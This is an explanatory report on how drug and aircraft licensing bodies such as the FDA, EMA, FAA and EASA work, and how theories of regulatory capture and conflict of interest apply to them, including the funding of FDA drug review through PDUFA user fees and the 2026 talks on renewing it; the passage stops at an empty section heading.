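# Licensing bodies for high-risk technologies and their safeguards against conflicts of interest

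## How drugs and aircraft are licensed

A licence is official permission required to sell or operate a product. Governments require one for a fairly small set of technologies, mostly those whose failures can kill people who had no way to judge the risk. Medicines and passenger aircraft are two of the oldest cases. A drug's licence is called a marketing authorisation or an approval, and an aircraft's is called a certificate.

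A licensing body grants, refuses, sets conditions on and withdraws licences. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) do similar work in the European Union, although the EMA cannot grant a licence itself. People who want governments to license general-purpose AI, such as large language models that can perform many kinds of task, often cite these bodies as examples to follow. Sceptics see them as a warning, because each depends on the industry it judges.

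### What a licence adds

Registration only puts a company or a product on a list. An American food factory has to register with the FDA, but the agency doesn't have to approve its biscuits before they reach a shop. A voluntary standard is a published set of requirements that a company may choose to meet, often because its customers ask for it, but a company that ignores it can keep selling. Liability applies after something has gone wrong, when an injured person sues and a court may make the company pay. The prospect of paying makes companies more careful, but no official examines the product beforehand, and a company can do more damage than it could ever pay for.

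Under a licensing system, the applicant must prove that a product is safe before the first sale, and is refused a licence if the evidence is missing. The FDA must approve a new drug in this way before anyone may market it. Dietary supplements, however, go on sale without its approval, and the agency must show that a supplement is unsafe before it can force it off the shelves. The two rules differ most in effect when little is known about a product, because the lack of evidence keeps a product off the market if it needs a licence but leaves it on sale if the regulator has to prove harm.

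The FDA accepts that every drug has side effects and counts a drug as safe when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Someone has to make that judgment, and much depends on who they are and what evidence they have.

### One drug at the FDA

An FDA teaching case follows an invented drug, lowagliflozin, whose makers have almost finished their laboratory and animal studies and want to know whether it lowers blood glucose in people with type 2 diabetes. Biotility's *drug development overview*, a guide from the University of Florida, explains that a company must go through the investigational new drug process before it begins any research on people. In that application, the sponsor (the company developing the drug) describes the human trials it proposes. The sponsor therefore needs permission to test a drug in people long before it can get permission to sell it.

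The trials run in three phases. According to the FDA, Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 a few dozen to about 300, and Phase 3 several hundred to about 3,000. The phases have much the same purposes in the US and Europe. According to EMA's *Authorisation of medicines*, researchers first check that the medicine behaves in the body as they expected, then look for the best dose and signs that it works, and finally compare it with other treatments in a larger group of patients.

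If the results look good, the sponsor usually meets FDA staff and then submits a new drug application. The application is meant to show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use in the population studied, according to FDA's *Step 4*. The agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is fit for review. After that it has ten months to reach a decision, or six in some priority cases, Business Insider reported.

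The agency's salaried doctors, chemists, statisticians, microbiologists and pharmacologists check the sponsor's studies for weaknesses in design or analysis and decide whether they agree with the sponsor's conclusions. Each reviewer writes an evaluation with a recommendation, which goes up to team leaders, division directors and office directors, depending on the type of application. Other staff inspect the factory. The agency checks the wording of the labelling, which tells doctors how to use the drug.

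The FDA relies on the sponsor's trial data rather than repeating the trials, and checks their integrity by sampling. Its investigators visit trial sites and compare the forms that doctors sent to the sponsor with the underlying medical records and laboratory results. According to figures from about 2007, the agency made some 300 to 400 such inspections of clinical investigators a year and put about 3 per cent of them in its most serious category, which covers numerous or grave deviations such as falsified data. That rate is low, but these inspections can only detect departures from a trial's plan or records, and are little help in judging whether the plan was good.

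The agency sometimes also convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, for instance when a drug is the first of its class or raises significant questions. The committee's vote is not binding. Mark Goldberger, a former director of one of the FDA's drug review offices, said that the agency generally takes the advice, "but not always". FDA officials make the final decision. If they do not approve the drug, they send the sponsor a complete response letter explaining why. The sponsor can then meet officials to discuss the deficiencies, ask for a hearing, send in new information or withdraw the application.

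For serious illnesses without a satisfactory treatment, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory finding or physical sign that probably predicts a benefit to patients but does not measure one. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug, received accelerated approval based on three large Phase 2 studies showing that it reduced the number of cancerous cells in blood and bone marrow. The manufacturer must continue testing after approval, and if the benefit fails to appear, the agency can withdraw the drug "more easily than usual", according to the FDA's *drug development and review definitions*.

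The FDA also keeps monitoring ordinary drugs after approval, because trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one user in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including at least one case. Rare harms therefore tend to turn up after millions of people have started taking a drug, and the FDA runs a surveillance programme to track reports of them.

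### How the EMA differs

The EMA has far less power than the FDA and borrows most of its scientists. National authorities, not the EMA, authorise clinical trials in the EU. When a company applies to market a new medicine across the Union, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use assesses the application. The committee has one member from each EU country plus Iceland and Norway, and up to five further experts. Two members from different countries, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, lead independent assessments with teams from their national agencies. Other members peer-review the assessments, and the whole committee then discusses the result and votes, reaching consensus in 90 per cent of cases. The committee can only recommend a decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the legally binding one within 67 days of receiving the recommendation, and each country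 then settles its own prices and reimbursement. The assessment takes up to 210 days of active work, or around a year including pauses while the company answers questions, according to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*.

A reform of EU medicines law, which the European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, will change some of this. The new law enters into force on 23 December, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. It shortens the scientific evaluation from 210 days to 180. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reports that the EMA will also keep only two of its five committees for human medicines: the one that assesses new medicines and the one that monitors their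 safety afterwards.

### One airliner at the FAA

A drug company needs one main permission to sell, while an aircraft manufacturer needs permission for the design, the factory, and every aircraft that leaves it. The National Academies note that American rules have separate requirements for each of these three.

Licensing an airliner starts with its design. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the manufacturer briefs the agency on the proposed airliner and applies for a type certificate, which is the authority's finding that an aircraft design meets its safety requirements. The two sides then agree on those requirements, and the FAA formally establishes the certification basis, the set of rules that the design has to satisfy. Most of the rules already exist, but the agency can write special conditions for novel features that fall outside them. It can also grant an exemption, or accept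 that some other feature gives an equivalent level of safety.

An aircraft system failure that would be catastrophic must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour and must never result from a single fault, according to *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*, an aviation safety reference article. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. No test programme could measure a rate that low, so the manufacturer has to argue from the design that the aircraft meets the limit, based on how often each part fails, which failures could coincide, and what the consequences would be.

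For each regulation, the manufacturer drafts a certification plan that specifies which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show compliance. The FAA decides whether the proposed method is technically sound. Once it accepts the plan, the manufacturer supplies engineering data and safety assessments and carries out ground and flight tests. FAA staff check that the prototypes match the drawings, and they authorise and oversee the official flight tests. The manufacturer then certifies that the design meets the agreed certification basis, an FAA board holds its final meeting, and the agency issues the type certificate without needing confirmation from any other body.

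FDA drug reviewers judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks once the results are in. Aviation officials make many of their hard judgements near the start, when they set the rules and agree on what will count as proof, and most of the later work is checking. A company trying to influence an aircraft's licence would therefore be more likely to succeed early in the process.

A type certificate does not itself authorise anyone to operate an aircraft, as the textbook *Airworthiness* points out. To build the aircraft in series, the manufacturer applies for a production certificate, and the FAA audits its quality system, inspection methods and control of suppliers. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate. US regulations, in *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, define an airworthiness approval as a document certifying that the aircraft conforms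 to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. At this last stage the FAA in effect relies on its earlier audit, since a manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain the document for each new aircraft "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*.

### How EASA differs

EASA has certified European aircraft designs since 2003, and its *Aircraft certification* describes steps close to the American ones. Unlike the EMA, it issues the type certificate itself, while national aviation authorities normally issue the certificates for individual aircraft. EASA must also approve the design organisation, which has to show that it has the necessary procedures, skills and resources. The agency then sets a "level of involvement" for each project and concentrates on the areas it considers riskiest. Certifying a large airliner usually takes five to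 seven years, according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*, which uses the Airbus A321XLR as an example. Airbus wanted to build an extra fuel tank into the fuselage, which the existing rules did not fully cover, so EASA wrote special conditions on crash safety, fire and the protection of occupants. Certification involved more than 400 joint meetings of technical experts, 900 hours of test flying and over 500 documents. After certification, the company must report any occurrence that could make the aircraft unsafe and propose a remedy, which EASA has to validate. The American and European authorities also validate each other's type certificates, so a mistake made by one can be accepted by the other.

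### What the licensing bodies need from the companies

These bodies could not do their work without money, people, data and technical judgement from applicants, and each of these gives a company some way to influence the result.

Companies pay much of the cost of licensing. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay user fees that fund the FDA, which in return accepts time goals for its reviews. The EMA argues that companies should bear most of the cost of regulation because they will earn the revenue. EASA also charges fees, on a scale based on an EU regulation, according to its guidance for applicants. The FAA, by contrast, is funded mainly by aviation taxes and money from Congress.

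The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix with money. Someone who can evaluate a Phase 3 trial or a flight control system probably learned to do so in the industry or alongside it, and may well go back. The EMA can draw on the staff of about thirty national agencies, but it still consults external experts in about a quarter of its assessments of new medicines. The specialists who know most about a disease are often the ones companies have already hired for advice or trials.

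Licensing bodies depend on applicants most heavily for data. Drug companies design, pay for and report their own trials, and aircraft manufacturers build and fly their own prototypes. A licensing body can set rules for this work and send inspectors, but it judges a product mainly from studies that the maker chose to carry out. The EMA tries to compensate by publishing the clinical study results that companies submit, so that outsiders can look for anything its assessors missed.

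Technical judgement is easy to overlook because it does not appear in a budget or a list of staff. The manufacturer's engineers know the new design better than any official can, and they propose how to show that it complies. Officials can reject a proposal, but to do so with confidence they have to understand the system well enough to suggest a better test. After several years and 400 meetings, much of that understanding has come from the company. Aviation authorities have gone further and let company employees make some of the findings on the authority's behalf, which is called delegation.

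## Regulatory capture and conflict of interest defined

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own efforts, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could improperly influence how someone carries out an official or expert duty, whether or not it does. A licensing body that gets its money, staff and data from an industry is open to that industry's influence, but this dependence doesn't prove that the influence has worked.

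An FDA reviewer who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest as soon as the company's application arrives, even if the reviewer later recommends rejecting the drug. An agency may still be captured when its staff own no shares, if companies can get the decisions they want in other ways.

### Stigler's argument

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Most later writing on regulatory capture starts from his article, although he never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

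Stigler argued that a company could profit from the state's power to coerce, since only a government can tax people or forbid them to trade. He thought an industry might ask for cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products, or fixed prices. Barriers are often more attractive than subsidies, because subsidies draw in new firms that take a share of the money.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses very little. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year when Stigler wrote. That was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, and few people would spend days studying oil policy to save $25. Each oil company had far more at stake, so it had a stronger reason to organise.

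Politicians then supply the regulation because they need votes and money to stay in office. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to finance an opponent, while the voters who benefit probably never notice.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. The limits were tighter in states with short rail journeys, where trucks competed best, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and could therefore compete with the train, a difference with no obvious safety reason.

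Stigler's other test produced weaker evidence. He expected large, urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier than small, scattered ones, but more than half of the statistical relationships were not significant, and he concedes that the results "are not robust". Most of the evidence also concerns laws that legislatures passed, so it is less informative about officials who apply a law case by case, as drug reviewers do.

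### What would prove capture

Stigler was willing to infer a law's purpose from its effects: find out who gained, and you know whom the law was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners can't fail. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove the statement wrong;
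2. a shift in policy away from that and towards the industry's interest;
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining it by the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. For the FDA, the test would then be whether the drugs it approves meet the legal standard of safety and effectiveness. This works well for judging officials, but it doesn't help if the industry shaped the law itself, as Stigler thought usually happened.

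The third requirement excludes much familiar evidence. In an often-quoted letter of 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would gradually adopt the railways' view and shield them from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter only records what one interested observer expected. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting the full test, though even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. The board controlled entry to the American airline business, and Stigler wrote that it had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

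They admit that such a strict test may miss real cases. A company that wins officials over at dinner leaves few records, so its influence won't be identified by a test that depends on them. However, the strictness helps distinguish capture from several things that people confuse with it.

Bribery can be a means of capture, but a company that pays an inspector to pass one bad batch of pills has not captured the agency unless such payments repeatedly redirect its decisions. Regulators can also make honest mistakes without any industry influence. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other after the FAA had certified the model, and the crashes alone could not show whether officials had misjudged the design or the company had influenced them. Political interference comes from elected officials or their appointees, who may overrule a regulator to please voters or act on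 a grudge. It becomes capture if they do so for the industry and at its request.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regime or replaced it entirely. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common. Finding some industry influence at a licensing body is therefore usually a reason to reform the body rather than stop licensing.

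### Shared beliefs and status

Officials may also favour an industry because they have come to share the views of people in it, even if no one has offered them anything. The law professor James Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. Kwak argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially.

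Kwak cites experiments in which such ties affected behaviour even though they were arbitrary. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another study, experimenters labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. These were games, which differ greatly from decisions on drug applications, so they show that the tendency exists but not how strong it is inside an agency.

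Kwak's main case is financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. People often worked as both regulators and bank lobbyists at different points in their careers. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists. This movement between a regulator and the companies it regulates is known as the revolving door. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An employee of the institution's regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a company executive who had introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

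Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if companies had set out to shape officials' beliefs and the public had been harmed as a result. That is very hard to establish. Many of the deregulatory decisions of the period had respectable arguments behind them, and Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided the outcome. Kwak (2016) repeats this concession in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting how hard it is to find data on where regulators' children go to school.

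Financial rules don't cover this kind of influence. An engineer who has spent five years in joint meetings with a manufacturer's engineers may own none of its shares, want no job there, and still find its arguments easier to believe than a stranger's. An agency's mission may do more to limit it. Kwak suggests that people who join an environmental agency probably want to protect the environment, whereas before 2010 no US bank regulator had consumer protection as its main task, and few people became bank regulators to protect consumers.

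### Why conflict rules don't wait for proof

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the usual reasoning behind financial conflict rules in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Professionals have a primary interest that comes with the role, such as the welfare of patients or the validity of research, and secondary interests, such as income. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes a definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one.

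Most secondary interests, such as money, promotion or the good opinion of colleagues, are legitimate as long as they don't outweigh the duties of the job. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, explains that policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, not because it corrupts people more than ambition or friendship does.

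Since the definition is about conditions, a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. Experts often resent this and ask critics to look at their record instead. The National Academies reject this approach because outsiders can't see motives, and a reviewer makes so many small judgements that even a full investigation would rarely reveal the motives behind them. Such an investigation would also be slow and intrusive. Experts may also be wrong about their own motives, because they can be influenced without noticing.

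Reviewing decisions is not enough to guard against conflicts of interest. Most patients can't tell whether a drug review was sound, and the specialists who can may find out only after people have been harmed. Many decisions also have good reasons on each side, so the public has to decide whether to trust the person who made them. Requiring a person with a conflict to withdraw from the decision, known as recusal, protects both the decision and public trust.

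These arguments justify acting without proof of bias, but not treating every tie alike. The National Academies propose weighing how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Suppose two statisticians each own $50,000 of shares in a company whose trial they are reviewing. One follows a standard method and a colleague checks the results, while the other chooses the method and works alone. The second has the more serious conflict because that statistician has more discretion and less accountability. The size of the interest matters too, though research suggests that even small gifts can influence decisions.

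An FDA official must keep dangerous drugs off the market and also get good ones to patients quickly, and these duties can conflict. The National Academies call this a conflict of obligation. It is not a conflict of interest, and no recusal rule could remove it.

### The price of an agency's silence

Economists have asked how much it would cost a company to win over an agency, and how a government could make that too expensive. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) modeled a firm, the agency that regulates it, and Congress.

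Congress doesn't know whether the firm's technology is efficient or inefficient. An efficient firm would like to pass for an inefficient one, because Congress would then pay it more than it needs. The agency investigates and, with some probability, finds proof of the truth. Otherwise it finds nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it has found and tell Congress that the search failed, which would make an efficient firm more money.

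The firm need not pay in cash. Laffont and Tirole mention the hope of a later job, personal friendships, a company's restraint in criticising the agency, and campaign money for politicians who have power over it. All of these waste something along the way. A favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $1 plus some extra amount, λ, which reflects the legal risk, the effort of organising, and officials' distaste for the deal. If the firm's stake is S, the most it can usefully pass to the agency is

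S ÷ (1 + λ).

If the agency's silence is worth $10 million to the firm and λ is 0.25, the firm can offer favours worth up to $8 million to the agency, so Congress would have to make honest reporting worth at least that much. If gift bans, job restrictions and the threat of prosecution raise λ to 4, the most the firm can offer falls to $2 million. If Congress instead reduces the stake to $5 million and λ stays at 0.25, the limit is $4 million. With both measures, it is $1 million.

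In the model, Congress lowers the stake by giving the firm a weaker reward for cutting its costs, so the firm makes less effort to cut them. The public pays the resulting higher costs even if nobody ever colludes, and Laffont and Tirole suspect that capture has most of its effect through such precautions.

The model covers the price and cost of a monopoly's product, so it fits licensing imperfectly. A yes-or-no decision on a drug may be worth billions to its maker, and that stake is hard to reduce. A licensing body could give the same data to a second reviewer, so that one reviewer's silence would be worth less to the maker, or grant a limited licence first and a full one later. More importantly, the agency in the model gathers its own information, whereas drug and aircraft regulators get most of their evidence from the applicant, who may be able to hide a bad result without anyone's help.

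### Blame and excessive caution

Officials can also be too strict for reasons unrelated to industry. If the FDA approves a drug that kills 100 people, the victims can be identified, and Congress may hold hearings. If it takes two extra years to approve a drug that would have saved 1,000 people, the families of the dead probably never learn that the drug existed. An official who wants to avoid controversy will therefore worry more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying a useful one.

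*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the classic attempt to measure the cost of strict regulation. It examined a 1962 law that required companies to get FDA approval for their claims about a new drug's effectiveness before selling it. The paper found that the law markedly reduced drug innovation, and that patients lost far more from the absence of good new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. Critics at the time cited a fall in innovative new drugs from an average of 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation.

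McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) responded to Peltzman with a comment in the Journal of Political Economy. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy experts gave to studies of this kind. According to the essay, nobody could easily settle whether the FDA was too strict, because the risks and benefits are uncertain and weighing them depends on values. Peltzman's result is also evidence about the losses from strictness, not about whether fear of blame caused it, because the fall in new drugs followed a change in the law. Officials who simply applied the new standard would have approved fewer drugs too.

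More recent evidence also suggests that delay can be harmful. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that lower regulatory barriers for generic drugs after 2017 led to more competitors and lower prices, with benefits that outweighed some loss of innovation. It also reports that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. A pandemic is an extreme case because each month of waiting does so much harm. Still, a licensing body may have been too slow to begin with, so a decision to speed up is not in itself a sign of capture.

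### When companies want strict rules

Companies sometimes favour strict licensing because it can keep competitors out. Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and a licence is a convenient way to do it. An established company has already paid for its licence and has staff who know the procedure, while a newcomer has to find the money before it has sold anything.

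Drug regulation offers some evidence that strict rules can favour large firms. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* found that tighter rules were a major cause of rising costs and risks in drug development, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Decades later, Peltzman argued that large firms can bear the cost of FDA approval far better than small innovators can, even if the rules are good for health on balance (his essay is summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). A licence for general-purpose AI could have the same effect if only the largest developers could afford the tests.

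A rule that benefits large firms doesn't prove that they arranged it. Carpenter and Moss discuss a rule on cotton dust in American workplaces, which large firms stopped asking to change once they had complied with it. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that these firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also last because changing any rule is hard, or because the public likes it. They call it "corrosive capture" when an industry gets regulation weakened, and say that most of the alarm in recent decades has been about this kind. Since capture can make rules either tighter or looser, strictness alone is a poor measure of a regulator's independence.

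### Telling capture from cooperation

Frequent contact between a regulator and a company is also a poor measure of capture. EASA worked closely with Airbus on the A321XLR and still imposed special conditions on its fuel tank. EASA would have understood the tank less well if it had never met the engineers.

Officials' failure to enforce their own rules is a stronger sign of capture. Kwak describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US regulator of savings banks, let IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that the bank looked sounder than it was and avoided further restrictions. That decision is hard to defend as serving the public interest. Disregard for everyone outside the industry is a weaker sign, because a regulator may be right to reject what most commenters want. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, received more than 2,700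 letters about its plan to override state laws. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it.

The best evidence of regulatory capture would be a record showing that a company asked for a particular change and officials agreed to it without new data and against the written advice of their own staff. The FDA's written reviews would let a later investigator see where the agency changed course. If officials and a company settle a question in a meeting before anyone has written down a view, an investigator may find no evidence.

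## Who pays for the licensing body

Money is the easiest to trace of all the things a licensing body takes from the industry it judges. Drug companies paid for 77 per cent of what the FDA spent on drug review in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. A payment threatens a regulator's judgement only if it can change a decision, which depends on who sets the amount and what the regulator promises in return. The size of the share is therefore not enough to show a threat, though many people find it damning on its own.

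### The American drug fees

Congress introduced the fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). A company pays an application fee when it submits a new drug and a programme fee every year for each approved product. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the rates for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. An application that needs clinical data costs $4,600,753, and one that doesn't costs half as much. The programme fee is $416,857. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five per approved application, so one drug can cost its maker about $2.1 million a year.

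Many applicants pay no application fee. The law exempts most applications for rare-disease drugs, and the FDA can waive the fee for a small business's first application. In fiscal 2025 companies paid the fee for the equivalent of 68 full applications and did not pay it for 51. The fee is therefore a smaller obstacle to new companies than its size suggests, though they still have to pay for the trials.

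The FDA works out its rates backwards, from a total for the year. In FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the sum runs as follows:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base revenue, under a formula in the law | $1,434,377,467 |
| Inflation (5.0313 per cent) | + $72,167,833 |
| Hiring and retention | + $4,000,000 |
| Staff for new programmes | + $4,864,860 |
| Other direct costs | + $40,627,674 |
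| Target, to the nearest thousand | $1,556,038,000 |

Two other adjustments, for workload and for the size of the cash reserve, were zero that year. Application fees have to raise 20 per cent of the target, or $311,207,600. The FDA had received an average of 66.47 paying applications a year over the previous ten years, which gives a fee of about $4.68 million per application. Programme fees raise the other 80 per cent, from roughly 2,815 products at the 2026 rate of $442,213 each.

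Most of each year's increases become part of the next year's base. The first four lines of the table add up to $1,515,410,160, which RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports as the base for 2027. This helps explain why companies have begun to complain about rising fees.

The FDA sets its fees to meet an annual revenue target, so it has little to gain financially from approving any one drug. A new product brings in another programme fee, but the agency then divides the next year's target among more products, and the fee for each falls slightly. The FDA also keeps the application fee if it turns a drug down, and the company normally pays no second fee when it resubmits. The agency pools the money and describes the charges as "not a fee for service". A private certifier can lose business by refusing a client, because the client can hire another certifier.

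### Keeping public money in

If companies will pay for drug review, Congress has a reason to stop paying for it. The law therefore lets the FDA collect and spend the fees only when three conditions hold:

1. Congress has given the FDA at least as much for salaries and expenses as in 1997, after inflation and not counting fees.
2. Congress has specified the fee amount in that year's spending law.
3. The FDA has spent at least as much public money on drug review as in 1997, again after inflation.

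The conditions on public money are called triggers. The FDA met the first trigger in 2025 with an appropriation of $3.52 billion, against a minimum of $1.59 billion. It met the third by a smaller margin, spending $399 million of public money on drug review when the minimum was $288 million.

These triggers stop Congress from abandoning drug review, but they allow the FDA to become more dependent on fees. They set a minimum in dollars, which has stayed at the 1997 level while the cost of drug review has grown. Congress could have withdrawn another $111 million in 2025 without breaking the third condition. If companies had made up the difference, their share would have risen from 77 to about 84 per cent.

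The law allows a shortfall of up to 3 per cent on the third condition, or up to 5 per cent if the FDA then lowers its fees to compensate. If the shortfall is larger, the agency risks losing access to well over a billion dollars in fees. During talks on the next renewal, the FDA proposed matching this allowance to those in its other fee programmes, and mentioned the "uncertain budgetary environment". Industry negotiators, protecting their companies' money, defended the rule that keeps taxpayers contributing. According to the FDA minutes, they objected that industry might end up funding "an even greater share".

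Fees give the FDA some protection from politics. It carried $414 million in fees into fiscal 2026 and could use $335 million of that, enough to cover about eleven and a half weeks of operating costs. It can draw on that reserve to keep reviewing drugs if Congress fails to pass a budget.

### What companies get in return

The FDA's authority to charge drug fees expires every five years. The current authority ends on 30 September 2027, and if Congress doesn't renew it, the FDA loses the source of three-quarters of its drug review budget.

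Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates a commitment letter in which it promises to meet performance goals. The best-known goal is to act on 90 per cent of applications for new drugs within ten months for standard review or six for priority review. Either an approval or a complete response letter, which declines approval, meets the goal. In the current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the agency describes the text as the product of discussions with industry and public stakeholders.

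The letter then goes to Congress with a draft law. In 2022 the package included the proposed legal text, a justification for each change, the goals and a summary of public comments, according to the Congressional Record (2022). Congress can rewrite any of it, but a thorough rewrite is unlikely because members receive a finished agreement a few months before the money runs out.

The fee programme comes up for renewal every five years. A lapse would hurt companies as well as the agency, because companies' applications would wait longer. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urges Congress to act well before the next deadline. Companies seem to want the programme to continue, and use the renewal to bargain over its terms.

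### The proposal for 2028 to 2032

The FDA released the next proposed commitment letter in August 2026. It keeps the existing review timelines, according to *PDUFA VIII*, a summary by the Michigan biotechnology trade group MichBio. Companies would get more meetings about factory problems, both before they apply and after an inspection. The FDA could also extend a decision date once, by three months, to resolve deficiencies that inspectors found, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains.

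Base fee revenue would fall by $48.3 million, mostly because the FDA expects administrative savings, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). A company would pay half the application fee if its application included data from a Phase 1 trial run in the United States and begun after 1 October 2027. Only American companies could claim the small-business waiver. A company that had avoided the application fee because its drug treated a rare disease would pay half a fee when it first sought approval for a common disease.

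The discount for American trials came from the administration. According to *PDUFA VIII*, an analysis by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, industry tried to pair the discount with a simpler process for starting human trials, but the FDA declined to negotiate on that process. A fee schedule that governments renegotiate every five years is open to political bargaining as well as commercial pressure.

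Industry had far more access to these talks than patients did. Between 4 November 2025 and 9 January 2026, the FDA held 57 sessions with industry and three with patient and consumer groups, according to a count of the meetings in its *PDUFA VIII*. This is partly because the FDA split the industry talks into six groups that sometimes met on the same day. The meetings also differed in kind. At a session in March 2026, people from Amgen, Bayer, Johnson & Johnson and the trade associations BIO and PhRMA went through the draft wording with officials. According to the minutes (FDA, 2026), industry accepted the agency's revisions and proposed another, which the agency accepted.

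Patient and consumer groups met the FDA separately and mostly heard about results. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had asked at the outset for "full and equal participation" in the talks, in its *Comments regarding the beginning of negotiations regarding PDUFA VIII*. In April 2026 officials gave the groups an overview of a nearly finished agreement. Some worried that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety, and complained that nothing in the package measured whether the fees were producing "faster, safer drugs for patients", according to the FDA (2026) summary. In May, after the negotiations had closed, they asked whether the agency would publish the proposed changes to the law as well as the letter. This would depart from past practice, but officials would consider it, according to the same summary.

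At the public meeting on 16 September 2026, BIO and PhRMA presented alongside FDA officials on each part of the proposal. Twenty-two other speakers then shared 75 minutes, or under three and a half minutes each, according to the agenda for FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026). At least two of those speakers also represented industry.

The minutes provide unusually detailed evidence for one element of the test for capture that Carpenter and Moss propose, because they show companies asking for particular changes and officials agreeing. They don't show that the changes harmed the public. The FDA also refused some requests. According to FDA minutes, industry proposed that the agency lose its workload adjustment for a year if it rejected an outside reviewer's advice to cut fee revenue. Later FDA minutes record that the agency could not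 agree to this.

The part of the proposal that most deserves suspicion would have the FDA pay an outside contractor to study first-round reviews and recommend ways to reduce complete response letters, missed dates and extensions. The Chamber of Commerce supports this because it thinks the FDA sends too many such letters for drugs it later approves. Fewer refusals could mean that companies are submitting better applications or that reviewers are being less strict. At the April meeting, members of the public groups asked whether the FDA had a percentage in mind. A numerical target for refusals would be much worse than a deadline, since reviewers could meet it by lowering the standard.

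Public comments closed on 16 October, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. An FDA official expected the November midterm elections to have little effect on user fee reauthorization, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

### The EMA, EASA and the FAA

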